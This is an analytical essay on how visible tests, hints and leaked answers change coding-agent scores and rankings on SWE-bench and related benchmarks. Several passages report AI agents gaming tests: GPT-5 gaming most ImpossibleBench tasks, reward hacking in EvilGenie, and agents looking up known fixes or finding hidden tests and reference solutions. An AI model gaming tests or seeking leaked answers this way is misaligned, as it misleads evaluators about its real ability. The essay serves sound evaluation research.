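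Li and colleagues checked whether agents that saw the fail-to-pass tests had passed them without fixing the underlying issue. They inspected 50 patches by hand, had GPT-5 label the rest, and found no cheating. Finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. GPT-5 may have missed cases, as the judges in ImpossibleBench did, but if there had been dozens, a judge that caught even half of them would almost certainly have flagged some. At a rate of 6%, cheating would account for about 4 points of the roughly 66% that agents resolved with the tests, so it can't explain much of the 44-point gain from the hint.

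GPT-5 gamed three tasks from SWE-bench Verified in TDFlow and 54% in ImpossibleBench, but it had far fewer opportunities to benefit from gaming in TDFlow. There it solved about 429 of 455 tasks honestly, which left about 26 where gaming could have helped. Three out of 26 is about 12%, which is still far below 54% but not negligible.

TDFlow also restricts its agents. They can't use a command line, edit files directly or change the test folders, and their prompts repeatedly direct them to the underlying issue. These limits may help, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' agent had both a command line and an editor.

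The instructions also differed, and small changes in wording can have large effects. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and report faulty tests instead of telling it to pass them all. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised the rate from 54% to 66%. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, Claude kept using its library in all three runs where the prompt described the tests as an aid and not the goal, but in only one of three runs without that warning. Even with the warning, GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in both runs where it used the tests. Li and colleagues told their agent that the tests were correct and that it had to pass them, so matching them exactly was consistent with its instructions.

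Part of the disagreement also comes from how the studies define reward hacking. Han and colleagues' reviewers looked for specific signs, such as disabled tests, code that runs only during testing, and fixed outputs copied from a test. A program whose features don't work together would show none of these signs, but Zhao and colleagues would count it as reward hacking. In EvilGenie, Claude Code's reward hacking rate on clear problems is 2.1% if only hardcoded answers count and 22.8% if partial solutions that exploit patterns in the tests also count.

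Length seems to increase some kinds of failure and reduce others. In ImpossibleBench, agents gamed the easier SWE-bench tasks more often than the harder ones, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of a complicated project. SpecBench's gaps grow with length mainly because large programs have more features that can fail to work together.

Test coverage also makes a narrow trick unlikely to go unnoticed on SWE-bench, because most solutions are short and the pass-to-pass tests check existing behavior. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) looked at patches that passed the developers' new (fail-to-pass) tests after the model had access to them. Of these, 5.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something that had worked before. Standard grading would catch these patches because it also runs the pass-to-pass tests.

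Far more incorrect patches pass when the tests are weaker. When Ahmed and colleagues used tests that a model had written from the issue, 21.8% of the Claude patches that passed them failed the real grading, as did 33.0% of the GPT-4o patches. Neither model had seen those tests while writing its first patch, so these failures came from incomplete tests and ordinary mistakes rather than gaming. Letting the models revise their failed patches against the tests raised the failure rates to 25.5% and 35.9%. Of the 22 Claude patches that passed only after revision, 14 failed the real grading.

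## Do visible tests change which system ranks first?

Visible tests raise nearly every system's score, but someone choosing between two systems mainly needs to know which is better. The lower-scoring system moves ahead only if its gain exceeds the other's by more than the original gap. If system A scores 60% and system B scores 55% with the tests hidden, B must gain over five points more than A to lead when the tests are visible. If both gain equally, A stays five points ahead, however large the gain.

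Visible tests are unlikely to raise every system's score by the same number of points when the systems start far apart, because the one with more failures has more room to improve. A more natural assumption is that every system solves the same fraction of the tasks it had failed. The lead then shrinks, but the order can't change. If A starts at 70%, B starts at 60% and each solves half of its failed tasks, they finish at 85% and 80%. B would overtake A only if it solved more than 62.5% of its failed tasks while A still solved half.

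The FeatureBench experiment fits this assumption quite well, since both models then solved slightly more than half of the tasks they had failed. GPT-5.1-Codex's lead over Gemini 3 Pro shrank from three of the 30 tasks to one, so Gemini would have moved ahead if it had solved two more.

Other systems could differ much more in how much they benefit from visible tests. A model that has memorized the names used in the original fix gains less from seeing the tests. A scaffold that can run the tests and debug against them should benefit more than one that can only read them. A model that exploits visible tests could even rise in the ranking without writing better programs.

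### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-Bench Pro

Deng and colleagues added requirements and interface details to SWE-Bench Pro. People wrote these partly from the tests, so they work as hints. These additions raised GPT-5's score by 17.5 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 14.5.

GPT-5 ranked first both with and without the added text. It led by 25.9% to 22.7% with the text, but by only 0.2 points without it. If the runs covered all 731 public tasks, that smaller lead is one or two tasks, so chance could have put Opus first.

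The 3.2-point lead with the added text is also uncertain, though it looks more solid. The standard error of a score, its typical chance error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, or about 1.6 points for each model here. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the lead would be √(1.62² + 1.55²), or about 2.2 points. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors, and this one is 1.4. The true lead could plausibly be from −1.2 to 7.6 points.

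It is even less certain that the added text helped GPT-5 more than it helped Opus. GPT-5's lead grew by 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.7.

These calculations probably overstate the uncertainty, because the two models attempted the same tasks. A task that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other, so an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts both scores, and the effect partly cancels out in the difference between them. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the tasks that one model solved and the other did not.

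GPT-5's 3.2-point lead amounts to about 23 tasks. If GPT-5 solved 42 tasks that Opus failed, and Opus solved 19 that GPT-5 failed, the standard error would be about 1.1 points and the lead would be significant. If the split were 112 to 89, the lead would still be 23 tasks, but the standard error would be 1.9 points and the lead would not be significant. Deng and colleagues report only the totals, which fit either case.

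A spending limit changed the order of two other entries far more clearly than the added text did here. With the full task descriptions and a limit of 50 turns, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and GPT-5 41.8%. When Deng and colleagues also limited spending to $2 per task, GPT-5 led 25.9% to 17.6%. Even if we treat the runs as independent, that 8.3-point lead is nearly four standard errors. The models had the same information in both settings, so an evaluator who changes the budget along with the hints can't tell which changed the ranking.

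### More names, same leader

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* compares three models at five levels of hint detail, so it better tests whether hints change rankings. Each hint lists declarations for some of the functions, classes and other named parts in the reference solution. The smallest hints cover only new names that the solution and its tests share, while the largest cover many names that the tests never use. The table shows how many of 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks each model solved.

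| Average number of names revealed per task | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 8 | 77 |
| 1.2 | 17 | 20 | 91 |
| 4.8 | 26 | 21 | 92 |
| 7.7 | 27 | 27 | 94 |
| 17.2 | 29 | 29 | 95 |

GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first at every hint level. Luna and DeepSeek each solved 18 more tasks with the largest hints than with no hints, so Luna's lead over DeepSeek was 66 tasks in both cases.

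DeepSeek and MiniMax did change places. DeepSeek led by three tasks without hints. With the smallest hints, DeepSeek solved six more tasks and MiniMax solved 12 more, which put MiniMax three ahead. DeepSeek led again, by five, with 4.8 names per task, and the two tied with more names. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance could easily produce swings of this size. If hints favored one of the two models, we would expect a steadier trend.

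The results on three other Python benchmarks were similar. Luna led at every level of detail, often by a wide margin, while the order of DeepSeek and MiniMax changed on all three. The largest reversal was on 26 tasks from SWE-rebench, where DeepSeek solved 11 and MiniMax 8 without hints, but DeepSeek solved 5 and MiniMax 13 with the largest hints. It seems odd that DeepSeek would solve six fewer tasks when given more names, and with so few tasks and one attempt at each, chance may explain much of the drop.

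None of these hints included test code. A model that can run the tests gets feedback that a list of names can't provide, and models may differ more in how well they use that feedback.

### Five systems with the same tests

Han and colleagues compared TDFlow with four other systems on SWE-bench Lite. All five could use the grading tests, and all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the differences between them come mainly from the software around the model and from how the researchers adapted that software to use the tests. The last column is the average cost divided by the share of tasks solved.

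| System | Tasks solved | Average cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 47.8% | $1.32 | $2.76 |
| ExpeRepair | 48.6% | $0.84 | $1.73 |
| SWE-agent | 49.0% | $0.89 | $1.82 |
| Agentless | 61.0% | $0.53 | $0.87 |
| TDFlow | 88.8% | $1.51 | $1.70 |

TDFlow's lead is too large to be due to chance. Its score appears to leave out 22 tasks that it could not run, but counting those as failures would still leave it at about 82%. Agentless, however, costs much less per solved task.

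Han and colleagues gave the systems access to the tests in different ways. For OpenHands, ExpeRepair and SWE-agent, they put the tests in the repository and named the failing ones in the prompt. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps and has no standard tools for searching files, so its prompt also included the failing tests' source code.

Agentless also had the advantage of writing up to 40 candidate solutions per task and using the grading tests to choose which one to submit. If each candidate had only a 5% chance of passing, and the candidates were independent, at least one of 40 would pass 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Real candidates for the same task tend to share mistakes, so the benefit is smaller, but still potentially large. Han and colleagues suggest that these repeated attempts explain why Agentless did so well. Its 61.0% therefore measures how often at least one of its candidates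 passed the grading tests, whereas an ordinary score measures how often a system passes with the solution it chose without them.

TDFlow, which runs tests repeatedly and uses debugging agents, was also built for cases where the tests are visible. The comparison shows which system is best at getting known tests to pass, but that system may not be the best at working from a bug report alone.

Han and colleagues do not report the five systems' scores with GPT-4.1 and the tests hidden, so we cannot tell whether seeing the tests changed the order. They note that ExpeRepair had the best published result on SWE-bench Lite when systems could not see the tests, yet it came fourth of five here. This suggests that visible tests may have changed the ranking, but the published results come from systems using different models, so the switch to GPT-4.1 could account for ExpeRepair's lower place.

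The choice of model can affect how scaffolds rank. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analyzed the public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds. Some scaffolds changed places when the model changed. For example, Agentless and a scaffold from the company EPAM ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite order with GPT-4o. Different teams made these submissions at different times, so the scaffolds may not be the only cause of the differences. Still, the three lowest systems in Han and colleagues' comparison are within 1.2 points of one another, so their order could easily change with another model.

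### Leaked answers on SWE-bench Multilingual

Agents sometimes find answers the evaluator never meant to show them, and this can also affect rankings. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. The company ran agents in an ordinary setup and then in a restricted one that removed the project's version history, which could contain the original repair, and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages.

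On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the restrictions lowered all 18 scores. Some of the scores come from the same model run at different levels of reasoning effort. The table shows five of the 18.

| Model and effort setting | Ordinary score | Ordinary rank | Restricted score | Restricted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 1 | 82.03% | 1 |
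| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 8 | 74.36% | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 9 | 71.60% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 10 | 75.20% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 15 | 76.06% | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 switched order between the two setups. Opus 4.6 led by 0.9 points in the restricted runs. The ordinary setup raised GPT-5.4's score by 3.8 points and Opus 4.6's by only 0.3, which put GPT-5.4 ahead by 2.6 points.

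The top of the ranking was much more stable. The same three entries came first, second and third in both setups, and the same four entries took the next four places, with one swap between neighbors. Lower down, scores were so close that small changes in score moved entries several places. Eight of the 18 restricted scores fell between 74.2% and 76.1%, and Jain gives no margins of error, so Opus 4.6's rise from 15th to eighth may be partly luck.

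Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from ninth to last. Without access to the answers, its SWE-bench Pro score dropped from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%. Access had therefore narrowed Opus's lead from 19.0 points to 12.4, but Opus scored higher than Composer in both cases.

On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's automated review judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Those attempts account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the restrictions lowered the score by only 14.1 points, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Discarding every attempt in which a model found the answer would therefore underestimate what the model could do.

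Most of these leaks revealed the repair itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of seeing only the tests. In a few cases, agents found the tests. One found a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the reference solution, and another obtained the test files and copied the exact error message the tests checked for.

The restrictions may also have removed legitimate help. An agent without internet access can't look up a library's documentation, so some of the lost points may be unrelated to leaked answers. Jain also notes that the size of the drops depends on the prompt.

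Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, since Jain argues for benchmarks built from private code and offers the company's own CursorBench as an example. But Cursor's model comes last in the published comparison, so it seems unlikely that the comparison was meant to flatter it.

### A leaderboard without a clear leader

In Liu and colleagues' data, two submissions tie for first on SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard, so the ordinary scores give no single leader for hints to change. Each submission solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solved 378 of the same tasks, and each solved 18 that the other failed.

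Liu and colleagues compared neighboring systems in the top 30 using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks on which two systems got different results. None of the 29 neighboring pairs differed significantly. The median pair was one task apart in total but had different results on 61 tasks. With 61 such tasks, one system would need to lead by about 17, or 39 to 22, for the difference to be significant.

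This does not prove that the neighboring systems are equally good, because the benchmark may be too small to show the difference. The top ten systems all solved the same 285 tasks and none solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 could help rank them.

The method does find differences when they are large enough. When Liu and colleagues repeated it on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and submissions scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs differed significantly. Even the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified fall into two or three groups, depending on how strictly the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons.

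Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, using the leaderboard from 1 September 2026. The top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single group. The largest gap between neighbors was 1.4 points, but the paper's method could reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more.

Small changes in scores can reorder rankings this close. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened overly strict tests and counted every answer that then passed, 28 of the top 30 submissions changed rank, some by as many as ten places. For example, a submission from Sonar had solved 396 tasks, and one using Trae had solved 394. The looser tests added 41 tasks to Sonar's total and 45 to Trae's, which put Trae ahead by 439 to 437.

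The submissions gained between 33 and 60 tasks each, while the scores of Liu and colleagues' top 30 spanned only 44 tasks. Gains that vary this much would reorder such a list even if they had little to do with ability, so a change in order does not show that the strict tests had ranked better systems too low.

Dong and colleagues tested how much reordering to expect from chance. They used stronger tests from earlier research, which rejected 17.7% of the median system's passing answers and reversed 8 of the 18 untied pairs of systems ranked next to each other. Removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight pairs, so the new order of neighboring systems was no more meaningful than the old one.

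With the original tests, 23 of the top 30 systems were statistically tied with the leader. The stronger tests reduced the leading group to five. Changing the tests can therefore reveal real differences between groups of systems, even when individual ranks remain mostly noise.

If two systems are one task apart when the tests are hidden, showing the tests will often change which one ranks first. A change in order is evidence that seeing the tests helps one system more than the other only if the difference between their gains is larger than chance would explain.

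### When every system passes

Visible tests can also create a ceiling effect, where scores are too close to the maximum to show which system is better. Li and colleagues' agents came close to this when they received all five kinds of information and solved at least 97% of the tasks. Two models that score at least 97% can differ by at most three points, or 14 of the 459 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Li and colleagues used, however far apart their scores were without that information.

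Seeing the tests can be enough to bring a system fairly close to the maximum score. TDFlow scored 94.3% on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' tests, so a perfect system could beat it by only 5.7 points. Scores this high usually make the order of systems harder to see rather than reversing it, but the small gaps make it more likely that two systems will switch places by chance.

The ties on the public leaderboard have a different cause. Its top ten systems were too similar for 500 tasks to separate them. They scored between 76% and 80%, but together they solved 91% of the tasks by Dong and colleagues' count, so each system still had many solvable tasks left. These submissions date from 2025 or earlier. The best reported score had reached 97% by September 2026, so the newest models are near the maximum score even without visible tests.

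Dong and colleagues show the effect of a true ceiling using ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. The official scores separate the top ten models into three groups. When they instead counted each contest as a pass if the model beat the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 and all ten were statistically tied. Both analyses used the same solutions, so the change in scoring alone removed the ranking.

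Making the test harder can create the opposite problem, a floor effect. When Dong and colleagues raised the passing mark to the contest winner's score, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 failed every contest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 may have been close to a floor on SWE-Bench Pro without its added requirements, where both solved about 8% of the tasks. Their near-tie may mean only that the tasks were too hard, or too dependent on guessing, to show which model was better.

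Systems that all pass a task can still differ in how well they do it. Dong and colleagues reran some tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and recorded measurements that the grading normally discards. In one task, agents had to speed up a financial calculation. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in every run, but Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two.

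## Which claims can a score with visible tests support?

If an agent scores 94% when it can see the tests, that score is useful to a team that writes tests first and wants an agent to write the code, but much less useful to a team that plans to give the agent users' bug reports. Researchers in educational testing have long dealt with this problem by treating validity as a property of a conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test.

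### From a score to a conclusion

Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity concerns the meaning people give a score and any action they base on it. Scores also depend on who takes a test and under what conditions, so evidence from one setting may not hold in another.

Three American organizations for education research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME) take the same view in their joint guidelines, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. They define validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and they consider it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test". For example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in suitable courses doesn't justify using its scores to evaluate teachers.

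Some theorists object that this definition confuses what a score means with whether people should use it. Shepard (2016) defends the definition, arguing that people design tests with a use in mind, so validity research should consider that use too.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the idea into a method. The evaluator writes out the whole argument that leads from the score to the final claim, including its assumptions, and then checks every step. A guide to the method, *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, lists four steps. For a coding benchmark, they would be roughly:

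- Scoring: an answer that passes the grading tests is correct, and one that fails is wrong.
- Generalization: a system that does well on these tasks would do well on others like them.
- Extrapolation: it would also do well in real software work.
- Implications: a company should therefore use it.

False failures, where the tests reject correct code, undermine the scoring step. Showing the model the tests can fix that step but weaken extrapolation to real development work, because a developer fixing a new bug rarely starts with finished tests for the fix.

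Kane warned that strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adds that two steps can each have good evidence and still not connect, because their supporting studies examined different things. One study might test a model on legal questions, and another might check memos that lawyers had reviewed. Both concern legal work, but neither shows how well the model's own answers would work in practice.

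### Irrelevant clues and missing skills

Testing researchers use the term "construct" for the ability that a score is supposed to reflect. Messick describes two main threats to validity. One is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the ability affects the scores. The other is construct underrepresentation, where the test misses important parts of the ability.

Factors unrelated to what a test is meant to measure can raise or lower scores. Difficult wording in a test of subject knowledge gives poor readers scores that are too low. Clues in a question give some people scores that are too high, and so does familiar material, such as a sight-reading piece that a musician already knows.

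In a coding benchmark, a hidden test that requires a function name the model can't guess makes the task harder for reasons unrelated to programming skill. A visible test that reveals the name can make the task too easy, and so can a fix the model has memorized.

Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on what the score is used to claim. Messick's example is skill at communicating mathematical ideas. It might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of a broader ability that includes both. Similarly, finding a function's name in a test is part of the task if the claim is that a model can write code for a given test suite. If the claim is that it can work from a bug report, the name is an extra clue.

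### What benchmark papers say they measure

This analysis is possible only if someone has specified the claim, and benchmark papers are often vague about it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They started with 46,114 articles and eliminated most of them with a keyword search and a screening by GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine experts then chose the final set and answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

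Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. Only 5.7% of the benchmarks it covers test code generation.

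*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine benchmarks from the published evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers could analyze the stated aims of eight. They found the intended ability explicitly named for only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, and had to infer it for the other six. Seven of the eight reported the share of tasks passed. Berndt and colleagues argue that passing tests may show that an agent can implement a solution, but not necessarily that it can understand requirements, design software or maintain it.

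### Four claims about a coding system

The table compares the evidence that hinted and unhinted runs provide for four common claims.

| Claim | Hinted run | Unhinted run | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can write code that meets a given test suite | Direct evidence | Score usually too low | Irrelevant influence: code written only for the visible cases |
| The model can resolve an issue from an ordinary description | Score usually too high | Better evidence, but false failures and memory distort it | Irrelevant influence: clues in visible tests, unstated requirements in hidden ones |
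| The model can settle design questions as a developer would | Almost no evidence about choices that the tests reveal | Weak evidence, because the tests reward one team's choices | Missing skills: tests check little of what makes a design good |
| System A is better than system B | Shows which is better at passing known tests | Shows which is better at working from the description, if neither has an unfair advantage | Irrelevant influence: anything that helps one system more than the other |

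A score with visible tests can support the claim that a model can write code that passes a given test suite. For this claim, the model is supposed to know the tests, so the names and messages in them are legitimate instructions. A model that can't see the tests has to guess some of those names and messages. Li and colleagues' agents scored roughly 66% with the tests and 21% without them, and the 66% is therefore better evidence for this claim.

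An evaluator needs held-out tests as well as visible ones to show that the model built what the tests describe. Evidence from a dozen Python projects may not apply to test suites for other languages or much larger programs.

An unhinted run better supports the claim that a model can resolve an issue. Epoch AI says such a run gives the model the issue and the code before the repair, which is what a project's maintainer would see. This is nearly right, but a maintainer can also read the replies to the issue and ask questions. In the Django constraint task, the name `violation_error_code` came from one of those replies.

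*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that grading with the original developers' tests is fair only if the task effectively forces the agent to make the same implementation decisions they did, and that real tasks are rarely specified that tightly. For this claim, a score can therefore be too low without hints and too high with them.

If hints never hurt performance and no wrong answer passed the tests, the share of these issues that a system could really resolve would lie between its scores without and with hints. For Li and colleagues' agents, that range would be about 21% to 66%, which is too wide to be very useful. Weak tests and memorized repairs could also raise the score without hints above the share that the system could resolve if the issues were new to it.

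GitHub issues may not be typical requests either. *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark*, from the Centre for Software Excellence, cites a Microsoft paper arguing that developers mostly instruct coding agents through informal chat. If so, even a perfect SWE-bench score would not fully measure how well a model understands what users want.

A hinted run provides almost no evidence that a model can settle design questions whose answers the tests reveal. For example, a model that copies `violation_error_code` from a test has not shown that it can choose a good name. An unhinted run makes the model choose, but only the developers' choice passes, and the model may have remembered it.

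Much of good design never affects whether tests pass. Gorinova and colleagues point out that an agent can pass every test while making the code worse in ways a reviewer would immediately reject. For example, it might duplicate existing code or ignore the project's conventions.

Project maintainers' decisions are better evidence. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject many of the AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's tests. The maintainers approved only 68% of the original human solutions, so even experienced developers evidently disagree about what is good enough to accept. METR adjusted the AI results for this approval rate.

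METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. Better prompting might fix many of the problems, and the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

Some newer benchmarks try to grade design directly. Berndt and colleagues describe FrontierCode, which combines tests with a language model's judgments of criteria such as whether a change follows the project's conventions and stays within its intended scope. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. This grading covers more of what developers care about, but Berndt and colleagues say researchers still need to check how well such judgments reflect code quality.

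A claim that one system is better than another needs to specify the task, such as satisfying known tests or working from a description. The systems may rank differently on these two tasks, but only if seeing the tests helps one system enough more than the other to close the gap between them.

*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that resolve rates support controlled comparisons but can't establish real-world ability on their own. Comparing two models, rather than two complete systems, requires controlling for the scaffold as well as access to the tests. Gorinova and colleagues collected nine Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries that all used Claude Opus 4.6 with different scaffolds, and their scores ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%.

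### Tests written before the code

The strongest argument for showing the tests comes from test-driven development. Han and colleagues envision people writing the tests and systems like TDFlow writing code to satisfy them. If companies work this way, hiding the tests withholds information the system would normally have.

Han and colleagues cite evidence that writing tests before code helps human programmers. In a study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft, it reduced defects per line of code by up to 90% but increased development time by up to 35%. In an experiment with 24 professional programmers, those who wrote tests first took 16% longer, and their code passed 18% more of a separate set of tests. Han and colleagues hope that language models can make up for the extra time by writing the code, but people would still have to write the tests, which is much of the extra work.

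The objection is that the developers' tests given to TDFlow came from finished pull requests, so they can include decisions that nobody had made when the user reported the problem. Some of the developers may have written their tests first, but they could still revise both the tests and the code before merging.

In the pylint task, a developer who wrote a test before starting work could have checked that the diagram showed `a : String`, as the user requested. The developer would have had no reason to import `get_annotation`, a function that did not exist yet, unless they had already planned the solution around it. In *Test-Driven Development*, Shore advises programmers to test what the code does, not how it does it.

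However, tests written in advance also contain design decisions. In *Canon TDD*, Kent Beck, who helped popularize test-driven development, explains that writing a test mainly means deciding how other code will call the new feature. He says decisions about how the feature works inside should mostly come later, although some end up in the tests. A developer testing Django's new error code in advance would still have had to name the argument. If a person has chosen that name and wants the model to use it, the name is part of the assignment rather than a leak.

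Beck's method also differs from a hinted run in timing. The programmer lists the cases to cover, turns one into a working test, makes it pass, tidies the code if necessary, and moves on to the next. Beck considers it a mistake to write all the tests first, because passing one test can change the programmer's mind about the others. An agent in a hinted run receives the whole suite at once, including any cases the developers discovered only while writing the solution. That is closer to working from a finished specification, which may be a good way to work, but the studies of human programmers did not examine that approach.

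There is good evidence that writing tests first can help people and that TDFlow can satisfy SWE-bench's tests. But the two findings involve different kinds of tests, so they don't connect, which is the problem Reynolds warns about. To connect them, researchers would need to have people write tests before any solution exists, then measure how well TDFlow does with those tests.

The closest available evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose agents did better with tests that a stronger model wrote without seeing the original tests. Tests written without the finished solution can therefore help, but we can't tell from this experiment how well human-written tests would work.

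### The missing safeguard in a copy of git

A benchmark can specify a task completely by showing the model the tests or, as SWE-Bench Pro is meant to do, by putting every requirement in the description. Gabor (2026) argues in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?* that this is fair but has a drawback, because a fully specified task mostly measures whether a model can follow instructions and implement them.

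Gabor asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of git, which developers use to track changes to their code. The result passed simple tests that the model could not see, but Gabor then found four problems. Two violated explicit instructions, so an evaluator could fairly add tests for them. The third was a defensible design choice. The fourth was dangerous, because the program let users commit and modify files outside the project's folder, but the instructions had never prohibited this.

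Gabor would call a test for this fourth problem too strict by the usual standards of a benchmark audit. Adding the prohibition to the instructions would fix that, but the evaluator could no longer find out whether the model would have thought of the safeguard itself, as a developer working alone would need to. Showing the model the test would have the same effect.

Gabor ran a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the task a few times with improved tests. It did better on average but still allowed access to outside files in 75% of the runs. Gabor recommends that benchmark builders leave out some requirements, especially ones that would be obvious to a human developer. Gabor also suggests that overly detailed tasks may partly explain why benchmark scores improve faster than agents' usefulness.

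One reader replied that a reasonable developer might leave this safeguard out of a first version, particularly without knowing what the program was for, and expected models to do better if told the code was for a large business. That is plausible, and a few runs of one task can't show how often models miss obvious requirements. But the real git refuses to add files from outside a project, so a developer asked to copy it had an example to follow.

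The same reader agreed that overly detailed tasks are a problem and hinted that SWE-Bench Pro was an example. But they suspected that ordinary vagueness was a bigger problem in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's audits partly support this view, at least for Verified, where reviewers found many tests that required details the tasks didn't state.

Gabor's argument does not justify those tests. Engineering judgment would not lead a model to the name `get_annotation`, but a careful engineer might well think to protect files outside the project. A benchmark could supply the name and still leave the safeguard unstated. The difficult cases are requirements that only some competent developers would meet without being told. An evaluator could ask several developers to attempt the task and count how many included the safeguard.

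Another reader suggested letting the agent ask questions. A second model would play the manager, hold more detailed requirements, and reveal them only in response to relevant questions. The evaluator could then measure whether the agent noticed what was missing and how many questions it needed. The manager would have to avoid volunteering too much, but the agent could learn an arbitrary name by asking for it, as a developer at work often would.

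## How can an evaluator measure the effect of hints and report it?

Most experiments on hints change several things at once. Li and colleagues let their agents both read and run the tests, and Deng and colleagues removed both the names and the required behavior from SWE-Bench Pro at the same time. An evaluator could separate these effects by running one system on the same tasks under five conditions, each adding one kind of information.

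| Condition | What the model gets | What the addition measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description only | The ordinary task description and the code | Nothing yet; this is the unhinted score |
| 2. Interface names | Also the names, file paths and exact messages that the tests require | What the model loses by guessing design details |
| 3. Prose requirements | Also a written account of the behavior that the tests check | How much required behavior the model misses on its own |
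| 4. Readable tests | Also the text of the visible tests | What exact examples add to a written account |
| 5. Runnable tests | Also a way to run those tests | What feedback adds |

The same held-out tests grade every answer, and the model never sees them in any condition. If the visible tests graded the answers, a model could do well in conditions 4 and 5 with code that handles only those tests. The held-out tests should check the same requirements as the visible tests with different inputs, and should not rely on any name or message that condition 2 leaves out. The median SWE-bench task has only one fail-to-pass test, so evaluators usually can't split the existing tests and have to write new ones.

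In condition 1, the held-out tests will still reject a working answer if its names differ from the ones the tests call. To count these false failures, the evaluator can edit a copy of the tests to use each failed answer's names, rerun it, and count the answers that now pass. If an answer still fails, its names were not the only problem.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, offer a way to write the requirements for condition 3. They work mainly at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, and they repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Under their rule, the instructions must state any behavior that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution produces it. For example, one task from the email program Tutanota originally specified which block of code to edit, and now specifies only which error the program must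 raise.

To check a rewritten task, the reviewers gave the new text to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. In a task from the security scanner Vuls, a test expected the application name `Sample`, while agents had followed the instructions and reported `Sample.app`. No system had solved the original task, but all five that tried the rewritten version, which said to drop the extension, solved it. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

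An evaluator should keep the scaffold, spending limit and instructions the same across conditions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, only the agents with tests had a clear rule for when to stop. It would be fairer to tell every agent that unseen tests will grade its answer.

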